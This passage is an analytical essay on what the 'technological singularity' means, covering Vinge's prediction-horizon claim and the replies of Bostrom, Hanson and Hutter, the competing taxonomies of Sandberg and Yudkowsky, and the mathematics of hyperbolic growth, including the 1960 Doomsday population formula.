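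Vinge moved between these meanings for the rest of his life. In the 1998 replies he defended a "mild form", in which progress after superhuman intelligence is less knowable than past progress, but said his intuition still favoured a strong form. Vinge (2005) used mild wording, "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". In the 2007 talk about what would happen without a singularity, he said events beyond it are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". In the 2008 interview he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people.

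In the 2007 talk, Vinge added that the comparison makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition". If unimaginability is part of the definition, no observation can count against it, because an event that people later understood would not have been the singularity. If it is instead a claim about what superhuman minds would be like, he needs to give evidence for it.

Vinge was not certain that the threshold would be crossed at all. In 2005 he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", since software might never make good use of better hardware, or a catastrophe might come first. He still thought it the most likely future that didn't involve a catastrophe. He had already written in the 1993 essay that "maybe it won't happen at all". He also argued there that nobody could prevent a singularity if one was possible, which is different from claiming that one was possible.

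### Bostrom's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who split Vinge's idea into three separate claims, thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. He pointed out that this is a strong claim, because it means that people know little about the world after the singularity and can't find out more. Anyone convinced of that would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell how present actions would affect what comes after it.

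This shows that nobody can consistently believe the future is completely unknowable and also advise people on how to get a better result. It doesn't prove that the future is knowable, because complete unknowability could be true even if it made such advice pointless. Vinge gave advice of this kind. In 1993 he compared people to someone starting an avalanche, who is free to choose the first push but may not know which push is right. In 2005 he urged people to try for a soft takeoff, a transition lasting years, because he feared a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He recommended public research into ways of strengthening human thought with computers, so that researchers could keep up with events. That advice makes sense only if we can expect some routes to the singularity to end better than others.

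Bostrom also gave examples of what people could predict. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, people should be able to predict some of their behaviour using economic reasoning. People should also be able to influence the first superintelligence's values, since they would create it. An agent with very advanced technology would make the world match its values, so a forecaster could list the values its makers were likely to hold and work out what kind of world each would produce.

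These predictions rest on assumptions. Bostrom acknowledged that the last one fails if the makers give the machine values they didn't intend. He also conceded that knowing its values might not be enough. If a superintelligence set out to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, people might be unable to calculate what arrangement of matter would achieve that, or to imagine what living there would feel like. In that respect, he accepted that such beings might be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. But people could still predict a good deal about what the beings would do. One reasonable forecast is enough to refute complete unknowability, even if some of Bostrom's forecasts don't come true.

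### Hanson and the goldfish

Hanson thought the goldfish comparison was a mistake because it assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that none can understand another far above it. A goldfish fails to understand people, he thought, because it seems to have no abstract understanding at all. People have general language, logic and sciences of the mind, and he saw little reason to think that a new kind of mind would be impossible to explain to them. A single person can manage only so much complexity, but groups already understand things that no member does. He saw the future as a "fog of possibilities" that thickens with distance, as it always has, rather than as an opaque wall.

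He continued to apply ordinary economics to the supposedly unknowable future. If smarter or faster minds make some calculations cheaper, some kinds of production become cheaper and output jumps once, but this does not imply that output grows faster from then on.

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the discussion, argued that even the insect version of the analogy allows some prediction. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it avoids large animals, and this often saves it from people who want to catch it. Its simple model of the world works for the few things it covers. People might likewise draw some simple conclusions about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts, and Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution was an example.

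In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) uses a selection argument to predict how a society of artificial agents would develop. If many agents share a limited supply of computing power, those that aim to acquire more will tend to get it and spread, while the others die out. Before long, the society will consist mainly of agents that compete for resources, whatever goals its designers began with. Hutter notes that this would not hold in a tightly regulated society or in a world with only one mind. The forecast is therefore conditional, but it gives people some knowledge of a world whose inhabitants they could not otherwise understand.

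Vinge conceded much of this. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that a mind with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a "more level-headed view" of superhumanity increasingly plausible. He described a creature whose conscious part is no deeper than a person's but which draws on vastly better unconscious processing, rather like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People could imagine such a creature fairly well, even if they could never reproduce its intuitions.

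Hanson had also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" that kept clever people from thinking past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to silence others. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". With his replies he included a 1996 essay, which he introduced, with a smiley, as one "possible flavor of unknowability". The essay imagines the world after the singularity in some detail. In it, billions of linked minds exchange knowledge as freely as bacteria exchange genes, and they merge and split as companies do, so the losers in a competition seldom die.

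In *Singularity*, a message to the same mailing list, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", but he still disagreed with Vinge about the timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would agree that they could hardly imagine what their descendants might become after a billion years of improving technology. Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson took Vinge to be assuming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster over the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

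Finney replied that computers might so far have been too weak to make a difference. The disagreement is now about how much will change and how fast, which people can investigate by ordinary means, rather than about whether they can know the future at all.

### Unknowable to whom?

When Vinge used the word "singularity" on the 1982 panel, the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with everything except the word. Moravec told him that someone who took part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible, and added, "I intend to ride that curve". In two of Vinge's four routes, people do take part in the change, because they become more intelligent themselves.

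In *Singularity*, another message to the list, Vinge (1998) accepted that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon that moves back as they approach it. He kept the word "singularity" because he doubted that this would still be the same person. A human child develops from a fertilised egg and in some sense includes it, but he found it odd to describe this as the egg moving on to better things. He also thought that if parts of a mind can split off and merge, it becomes hard to say that "we" have travelled anywhere.

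This supports the name "singularity" more than it supports the claim that the future is unknowable. Whether an enhanced person is still the same person doesn't change what they can understand. By 2008 Vinge said that his claims about unintelligibility might be "a moot point if, as we go there, we become smarter ourselves".

A prediction horizon therefore depends on the observer. It may exist for a person in 1993 who tries to describe 2100, and for a person in 2100 who has refused every enhancement, but not for that person's enhanced neighbour.

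### Predicting the result without the moves

Later writers named a more precise idea after Vinge. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, in any activity too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as it did by making that move yourself. So when its programmers built a machine that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves.

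They could still predict that it would try to win, and the better it became, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. The article calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, which combines less confidence about an agent's actions with more confidence about their result. The article explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

The article illustrates the difference with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. You would also suspect that a bad-looking move from Deep Blue had a strength you missed, whereas one from RandomBlue is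 probably just bad.

We can therefore test the belief that a player is highly intelligent, even when it doesn't let us predict any of the player's moves. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* raises the same question about Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player would guess the same next move for both, but can still expect Kasparov to win.

A reader of the Arbital page objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations on paper, though the reader admitted this would take far too long. The moves are therefore knowable in principle, even though people can't predict them using only their own brains in a limited time.

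Chess is an easy case in that everybody knows what counts as winning. To predict the result of a superhuman mind's work, people would have to know what it wanted. *Vingean uncertainty* offers a partial answer for cases in which they don't. Someone who found an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables could infer that it moved energy efficiently, and that an intelligence had designed it, without knowing what it was for. But they could infer this only after finding the machine, and could not have predicted in the same way what the aliens would build.

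When people know the goal, greater intelligence can even make part of the future easier to predict. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, people might be able to achieve any goal they could state and whose success they could measure objectively. In 1998 he accepted counterexamples from another commentator, Michael Nielsen. The suggestion was still a forecast about the world after the singularity, although Vinge did not explain how anyone would reach the goals.

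### What insiders and outsiders would see

Bostrom and Hanson asked what people could know beforehand, while Hutter asks what anyone would notice during an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. He calls these programs insiders, and the ordinary people watching at ordinary speed outsiders.

In the first case, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. Outsiders could at first record what the insiders did and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only coarse physical properties such as heat. Hutter also argues from information theory that an efficient society has reasons to compress its data, and that perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise to anyone who can't decompress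 it. He doubts that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence. Vinge had similarly suggested in 1998 that people might take a superhuman creation for "just another force of nature".

The insiders might notice even less. If the extra computing power speeds up their minds and their surroundings equally, their days feel the same as before, except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra power is used to add inhabitants, no individual becomes faster or cleverer, although the society as a whole might. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, and asks whether one has happened at all if neither group experiences it.

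Hutter's cases don't support such a general conclusion. The insiders miss the explosion because he assumes that either all of them speed up together or none do. He admits that a real society of this kind would contain fast and slow minds of different abilities, though he thinks his conclusion still holds. But a slower insider in that society could watch faster ones pull ahead, at least for a time. Outsiders would also see a great deal if the computers spread outward and took over more and more matter. People would then be competing for resources with something much more capable than themselves, and Hutter expects that they could only flee, and that eventually even fleeing would be impossible.

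Outsiders also miss only the later part. Hutter expects them to see thinking speed up, and perhaps intelligence increase "up to a certain point". They could therefore observe machines passing human ability, even if they could not later measure how far ahead the machines were.

Hutter also considers the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, there is a best way to play that no being, however clever, can improve on. If the same were true of the world in general, and people were already fairly close to the limit, then more advanced minds would differ from human ones mainly in speed and information. Outsiders with good enough recordings of these minds could understand them by slowing the recordings down. Hutter doubts that people are so close to the limit but says he can't rule it out. Vinge's wall depends on intelligence being able to go far beyond the human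 level, and nobody has measured how far it can go.

### How much of the claim survives

The claim that the future beyond the singularity is completely unknowable is untenable. Vinge based it only on intuition and comparisons with animals, and he contradicted it whenever he described superhuman minds or advised people on how to reach them safely. People could use physics, economics, selection or knowledge of an agent's goals to predict something about a world with superhuman minds, though every such forecast depends on conditions that might not hold.

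The mild form of Vinge's claim is that superhuman machines would make the future harder to predict, and would do so sooner if progress sped up as he expected. This is reasonable so long as the machines are more than fast copies of human minds. People certainly can't predict in detail what better minds will discover, which follows almost from the meaning of "better". The same limit applies to human discoveries, since anyone who could state next century's best theorem today, with its proof, would already have discovered it.

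The goldfish comparison raises a harder question, whether people could understand superhuman discoveries even with an explanation. Hanson has the stronger argument about general features, because people can reason abstractly about minds unlike their own and goldfish can't. His argument is weaker for details, because an explanation that takes a thousand years to read is no use to a person, even if every line is clear. Dividing it among a thousand readers helps only if someone can put the parts together. How often explanations would be unusable in this way is an empirical question. People could study it by giving specialists the results of more capable systems, with the best available explanations, and testing whether they can use those results on new problems.

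The speed of the takeoff also matters. In a soft takeoff lasting years, people could revise their models as each new kind of mind appeared, and some people might become more intelligent themselves. A hard takeoff of 100 hours would leave no time for either.

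## How many different things does the term name?

Good described a process in which machines design better machines. Vinge combined the arrival of superhuman minds with a limit on what people can foresee. By the late 1990s, people were using "the singularity" for both ideas and several others, and a few tried to sort out the meanings.

### The 1998 discussion

Robin Hanson tried to focus discussion on one meaning of the term by asking for comments on Vinge's version alone. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that people rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it properly. His list of 34 invitees included himself, Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Hal Varian. Thirteen people sent comments, and Vinge replied to them. An open debate followed from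 6 to 20 September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

Hanson tried to focus the debate on Vinge, but the others preferred to discuss their own versions of the singularity. By 11 September he was complaining that many people saw "big fast change coming" but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it.

Yudkowsky answered that he didn't see the problem. He thought Vinge's idea was correct but "too abstract to be analyzed for correctness or flaws", and that someone had to turn it into a specific model with "challengeable assumptions" before anyone could debate it. People could then argue about questions such as how long computers would keep getting faster, or how a particular self-improving program would develop. Without such a model, he thought, they could only trade analogies and would never settle the argument.

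Hanson gave up a few days later, after reading Vinge's replies. His message, which another participant, Michael Lorrey, quoted on 16 September, begins "O.K. Uncle". He wrote that he had wrongly assumed Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention. By "singularity", Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but they weren't part of the concept, and Hanson thought Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

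This was a little harsh, since Vinge had reduced his position to two claims and conceded several points. But critics can't easily assess a claim that future progress will be "qualitatively less understandable". Yudkowsky's remedy would have made that easier, but it would also have produced a different singularity for every model.

Lorrey's response to Hanson shows how easily the term gained new meanings. He suggested that the singularity is the limit of what a person can imagine. In his view this limit moves away as people become more capable and so "will NEVER be reached", a claim that no event could disprove.

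### Early lists by Bostrom and Sandberg

Nick Bostrom's comment appears in the same collection as Brin (2000). Bostrom separates three things that people might mean:

- **Verticality:** at some point, technology develops extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** people create superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** beyond some point, people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

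Each of the three claims could be true or false independently of the others, which gives eight possible combinations. If a singularity requires all three to be true, one combination qualifies. If superintelligence is enough, four do, and if any one of the three is enough, seven do. Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three claims but couldn't tell whether Vinge meant all of them to be part of the definition.

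Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had made a different list, which the writer Damien Broderick reports in the same collection. The "transcension" is a change in which people become something completely different and unknowable, by enhancing themselves or by uploading their minds to computers. The "inflexion point" is where the S-shaped curve of progress begins to level off. The "wall", or prediction horizon, is the date after which people can't predict or understand much of what happens. Broderick points out that the wall resembles the transcension only because people don't know what lies behind it. A world could be too strange to predict even if the people in it had not been transformed in this way.

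Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous of these ideas. It was so overwhelming that people used it to end discussions, and they easily came to see it as destiny, which left them feeling helpless.

The two lists agree only about unpredictability. None of Sandberg's three varieties requires artificial intelligence, and his inflexion point implies almost the opposite of Verticality, since progress is fastest at that point and slows afterwards.

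Other contributors used the word even more loosely. Brin, a science-fiction writer, hoped for "some form of 'singularity'", by which he meant a shift to a more knowledgeable society. He saw the alternatives as self-destruction and a retreat to a more traditional way of life.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg later collected nine meanings from the literature and named some of their proponents, including the Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the physicists Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates exponential trends in technology. The Singularity Institute was a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The table's last column, which is not part of Sandberg's list, classifies each meaning by the evidence that would bear on it.

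| Meaning | Proponents | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | Forecast of a growth rate, with no threshold |
| B. Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of more | Gary Flake | Claim about cause and effect, which past data can test |
| C. Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Conditional prediction |
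| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | Capability threshold |
| E. Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vernor Vinge | Epistemic claim |
| F. Phase transition: a shift to new forms of organisation, such as posthumans succeeding humanity | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen | Forecast if it specifies the new form; metaphysical claim if history has to lead there |
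| G. Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings rewards and instability, and ends in a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West | Conditional prediction |
| H. Inflexion point: growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | Theodore Modis, the Extropians' FAQ | Forecast of a growth curve, which people could confirm only afterwards |
| I. Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a definite date | Few or none | Finite-time singularity, which few accept as a literal forecast |

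Only D sets a capability threshold, and only E is mainly about knowledge. Most of the others are about how something grows, so measuring that growth could provide evidence for or against them even if nobody ever built an intelligent machine.

F is the hardest to classify. Turchin and Heylighen wrote about "metasystem transitions", in which separate systems come under a new, higher level of control, as when single cells evolved into many-celled animals. If humanity has not formed such a superorganism by 2100, that would refute a forecast that it would do so by then, but not the belief that evolution must eventually produce one.

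Sandberg adds that a singularity may be local, affecting one machine or a small group, or global, affecting the whole economy. It may unfold at the speed of computers, hardware development, human life or history. Writers also disagree about whether the important feature is the sudden event, its uniqueness in history, the process or the long trend behind it. Two people could therefore agree that the term means an intelligence explosion while one imagines a program improving itself in a laboratory over a weekend and the other imagines an industry improving itself over fifty years.

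Sandberg thinks the nine meanings fall mainly into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He credits Bostrom with noticing this first, but Bostrom's corresponding claim, the second on his list, was only that people would create superintelligence, by whatever route. Sandberg's third group combines a process, the intelligence explosion, with one of its possible results, superintelligence.

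### Yudkowsky's three schools

In the best-known classification, Yudkowsky (2007) divides discussion of the singularity into three schools. Each has a modest core claim and a stronger one.

The accelerating change school, which includes Kurzweil, holds that people expect about as much change as they have already seen in their own lives, but should expect more because advances in technology speed up later ones. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence and other technologies will arrive.

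The school that Yudkowsky calls "event horizon" is Vinge's. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that smarter minds will make the future different in kind and stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being as intelligent as that mind.

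The core claim of the intelligence explosion school, to which Yudkowsky assigns Good and himself, is that technology which improves intelligence creates a feedback loop, since smarter people or machines can improve intelligence further. The strong claim is that this process can run away like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, the process produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits. If the average were 0.9, one improvement would lead to only nine more in total before the process stopped.

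Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is someone who describes 2099 by extrapolating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. The strong event horizon claim implies that nobody can make such a forecast, while the strong intelligence explosion claim implies that the forecast will be too low, because faster minds will be doing the research. These two claims also conflict with each other, because anyone who says that intelligence will rise until it meets physical limits is predicting something about a world that is supposed to be absolutely unpredictable.

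Yudkowsky also says that a thesis needs premises and a conclusion as well as a definition, and some of Sandberg's nine meanings may not meet that condition. The Extropians' FAQ had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, and Yudkowsky asks what would follow from that, or why the moment would matter. This is a fair complaint about that definition, though someone could answer it by giving reasons to expect growth to slow.

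The three schools are now a standard way to explain the term. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, the term has "a number of different meanings". The wiki describes the three schools and says that forum members mostly use the term to mean the intelligence explosion.

### Three cases that separate the meanings

**Superintelligence arrives slowly.** Suppose people build slightly better machines every year for eighty years, doing most of the design work themselves. They end up with superintelligence, but the economy grows no faster than before. This is a singularity in Bostrom's second sense and Sandberg's sense D, and also in sense F if the machines come to run society. It isn't accelerating change or an intelligence explosion. Of Yudkowsky's six claims, it fits only the core claim of the event horizon school, since a world with superintelligence would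 still be strange.

Sandberg's *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (2011) includes a model of this type, in which one form of growth overtakes another without any acceleration. The definition Thorstad uses excludes this case because it requires some quantity to grow at an accelerating rate and so cause a discontinuity in human history. His objections to the singularity hypothesis are to that kind of growth, so they don't rule out superintelligence arriving slowly.

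**Growth is fast, but there is no superintelligence.** In 1998 Bostrom considered a world with nanotechnology that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, but without superintelligence. He expected progress there to be very fast by the standards of the time, but he didn't think there would be a singularity, because people would still have to design anything complicated they wanted to build. His Verticality claim includes no minimum rate of progress, so someone who set a lower minimum could call the same world a singularity. It would probably satisfy Sandberg's senses A and B.

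*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines the singularity in economic terms, as a state in which the world economy and civilisation can keep going without human input. As long as machines need workers alongside them, building more machines eventually adds little output, so lasting growth also requires technology that makes workers more productive. Once machines can do every essential job, including research, the economy can keep growing just by adding machines.

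An automated economy that merely maintained itself would meet the definition, even if it did not grow fast and its machines were no cleverer than the people they replaced.

**Superintelligence is foreseeable.** Suppose the machines arrive quickly, improve one another and far surpass people, but their makers know the machines' goals and correctly forecast their main actions. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that such forecasts must have gaps, for the same reason that a weaker player can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves. But he accepts that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps.

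So this case is possible, and it counts as a singularity in Bostrom's first two senses, in Sandberg's C and D, and for Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion school, but not in Bostrom's third sense or Sandberg's E. If unpredictability is part of the definition, as Vinge sometimes suggested, then machines could transform the world within a year without a singularity occurring.

### Is the disagreement only about words?

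Bostrom asked whether, in a case much like the last one, people should say that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. He called this "a purely verbal question", though one worth settling so that people didn't talk past each other. He was right, because if two people agree about everything the machines did and how well anyone foresaw it, they can disagree only about what to call it.

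Much of the disagreement would remain if everyone stopped using the word "singularity". Hanson would still doubt that faster minds make the economy grow faster and faster, and Kurzweil would still believe that technologies arrive on a predictable schedule. The strong claims Yudkowsky distinguishes conflict because they describe different futures, at most one of which will happen.

The word also lets people use evidence for one claim as though it supported another. Sandberg observes that writers often conflate things that are likely, but not certain, to happen at the same time. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), for example, begins with Vinge's prediction that the world will pass beyond human understanding. It then identifies the singularity with a runaway intelligence explosion, and the event horizon with the creation of a system that can improve itself without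 human help. Each of these could happen without the others. A machine might improve itself a few times and then stop, as in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, and its designers might understand every version.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that occurs because people expect a technological singularity. Society behaves as if the technological singularity were already happening or could not be stopped. Some people may then speed up development while others restrict or prevent it. If they prevent it, the prediction will have helped make itself false. A social singularity could occur even if no machine ever became superintelligent, so people who use one word for both might take a panic about machines as evidence of what the machines can do.

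### Should people drop the word?

Sandberg says some critics want people to avoid the term because of this confusion. He agrees that it has led many people to assume that a technological singularity involves a mathematical one, and to dismiss the idea as physically impossible. One of the commentators in 1998 already hoped it wasn't too late to find a new name. He thought the mathematical associations encouraged apocalyptic thinking, and suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension", although Sandberg considered transcension the most dangerous idea on his early list.

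It is better to name the particular claim. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the book is not about the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under "the singularity". He could leave them aside because he had a defined term for his subject.

Recent scholarship gives him some support. In *Technological Singularity*, Harillo Pla (2026) says that the concept has no clear definition, but uses it both for a scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable and for one in which intelligent machines or enhanced people overtake ordinary humans. These definitions differ because machines could overtake people and remain under control, and enhanced people could overtake everyone else without any AI. Harillo Pla also discusses twelve scenarios collected by the physicist Max Tegmark, including one in which people keep a godlike AI confined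 and use it for their own purposes, which isn't a singularity by the first definition.

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues for keeping the term. He thinks most definitions are compatible and emphasise different aspects of similar events. Leaving aside those that are mainly economic or sociological, he defines the singularity as a period of greatly accelerated technological progress. Major breakthroughs come within very short times, and together they fundamentally change the human condition within a period that matters to an individual life. Erden calls the objection about infinity trivial because the word is an idealisation. He compares the singularity to a phase transition, a rapid and fundamental change at a critical point.

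This definition is clearer than most, but it keeps only some of the term's meanings. It includes fast growth without superintelligence if the effects are large enough, and it excludes superintelligence that takes eighty years to arrive. It doesn't require the future to be unpredictable. Nobody could use it to settle an argument without first adding numbers. A British person who lived from 1800 to 1880 saw the arrival of railways, the telegraph and anaesthetics, which arguably changed the human condition within one lifetime. Whether that was a singularity depends on how short "very short" is. Erden says people often think of problems being solved in days or weeks, which would exclude the nineteenth century, but he doesn't make this part of the definition.

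The case for keeping the word is stronger under Thorstad's definition, which makes it the name of a family of hypotheses. Anyone who uses the word this way has to say which quantity will accelerate, and critics can then examine that quantity. The definition leaves out several of Sandberg's meanings, but people can still discuss those as "superintelligence" or a "prediction horizon."

Forecasters would therefore lose little by dropping the word "singularity", but someone interpreting another person's forecast can't simply replace it with "superintelligence", because the speaker may have meant only that technology was changing very fast.

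## Does anything have to become infinite?

The objection that no real quantity can become infinite applies to a finite-time singularity, a mathematical result in which a growing quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. Several models of population and economic growth produce one.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Suppose that a quantity x grows according to the equation

x′ = k·x^φ

where x′ is the amount added per year, k is a positive constant, and the exponent φ (phi) says how strongly the present size of x feeds its further growth. Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^(φ−1).

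If φ is below 1, x keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls as x gets larger. If φ is exactly 1, the rate stays at k, so x grows exponentially and is finite on every date. If φ is above 1, the rate rises as x rises, and x reaches infinity at a finite date.

To find that date, look at 1/x^(φ−1), which shrinks towards zero as x grows. Its rate of change is −(φ−1)·x′/x^φ, and since x′ is k·x^φ, this is just −(φ−1)·k. So 1/x^(φ−1) falls by the same amount every year, and it hits zero, which is where x becomes infinite, after a time equal to its starting value divided by the yearly fall. If x starts at x₀, the time is

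T = 1 / ((φ−1)·k·x₀^(φ−1))

Let x start at 1 and k be 0.02 a year, so that x initially grows at 2% a year whatever φ is. If φ = 2, 1/x starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 a year, so after 50 years it reaches zero and x becomes infinite. If φ = 1.1, x becomes infinite after 1/(0.1 × 0.02) = 500 years.

| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5 |
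| 49 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | infinite |
| 250 | 12 | 148 | 1,024 | – |

With φ = 2, the doublings take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25 and so on, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, so infinitely many fit into 50 years. Growth with φ above 1 is called hyperbolic, after the shape of its curve when φ = 2. Good's argument requires this kind of growth for an intelligence explosion to speed up.

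After 49 years, the columns for φ = 1 and φ = 1.1 differ by only about 5%, which is less than the uncertainty in many historical statistics. Half a century of imperfect data might therefore not be enough to distinguish the two curves, even though only the φ = 1.1 curve ever becomes infinite.

### Is a model with an infinity in it a bad model?

Sandberg describes an economics paper that set two conditions for a plausible account of how knowledge grows. It must not become infinite in finite time, and it must not have started from zero at any finite date in the past. The first condition rules out φ above 1, and the second rules out φ below 1. (With φ = 0.5 in the example above, x was zero 100 years before the start.) That leaves only exponential growth, which requires φ to be exactly 1, though nothing in the research process obviously keeps it there.

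Sandberg replies that a simple model doesn't have to hold for all time. A model that reaches infinity at some date can still describe present growth well, as long as some factor it leaves out becomes dominant before then.

Exponential growth can't continue forever either, so anyone who rejects hyperbolic models for that reason should reject exponential ones too. A quantity that grows by 2% a year multiplies by about 10^86 in ten thousand years, and there are only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Sandberg points out that settling space would not help for long, because even at the speed of light the volume within reach grows only as the cube of time. Knowledge might escape this limit, since it is less clear that its growth depends on resources.

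### Why an exponential has no special point

Graphs of exponential growth seem to show a long flat stretch, a bend and then a steep climb. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued against calling the bend the singularity. He was responding to Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates such curves.

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On a graph of those ten years, the curve seems to bend at about year seven, when the quantity is an eighth of its final value. On a graph of the first twenty years, the vertical axis runs to about a million, the value at year seven is indistinguishable from zero, and the curve seems to bend at about year seventeen. The bend always appears about three doublings before the right-hand edge, wherever the graph ends.

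If a quantity doubles every year, moving ten years along its curve has the same effect as relabelling the vertical axis, because 2^(t+10) equals 1,024 × 2^t. People at any date on the curve see a flat past and a steep climb ahead, in the same proportions, so a singularity would always look near to them.

A hyperbolic curve, unlike an exponential, becomes infinite at a particular date. Changing the scale of the graph moves its apparent bend, as it does for an exponential, but doesn't move that date. If the logarithm of x is plotted, an exponential becomes a straight line, while a hyperbola still curves upwards. If 1/x is plotted instead, a hyperbola with φ = 2 becomes a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero at the date of the singularity.

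Kelly's argument therefore works against inferring a singularity from the shape of an exponential curve, but not against a claim about a capability threshold. The temperature of a pan of water may rise smoothly, but 100°C still matters because water boils at that temperature. Similarly, if machine ability grew exponentially and passed human ability in some year, that year could be important even though the curve looked no different there.

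### The population formula of 1960

The best-known finite-time singularity in the study of human affairs concerns population, not machines. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. According to its subtitle, human population would approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two millennia.

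"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" starts from the usual assumption in biology that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food and space. It suggests that people might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at keeping its members alive, and its percentage growth rate would rise with its size.

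They tested this on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. In terms of the general equation, φ comes out at 2.01. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%, which is remarkably small for a formula with three fitted numbers covering about a hundred generations.

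The table compares the formula with the actual population. The dates are mid-year except for the last.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |
| 1 January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The mathematician Sarah Hart's post *News just in* (2026), published the day before the predicted doomsday, gives the actual figures for 1926, 1974 and 2022. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) gives the figure of 8.3 billion.

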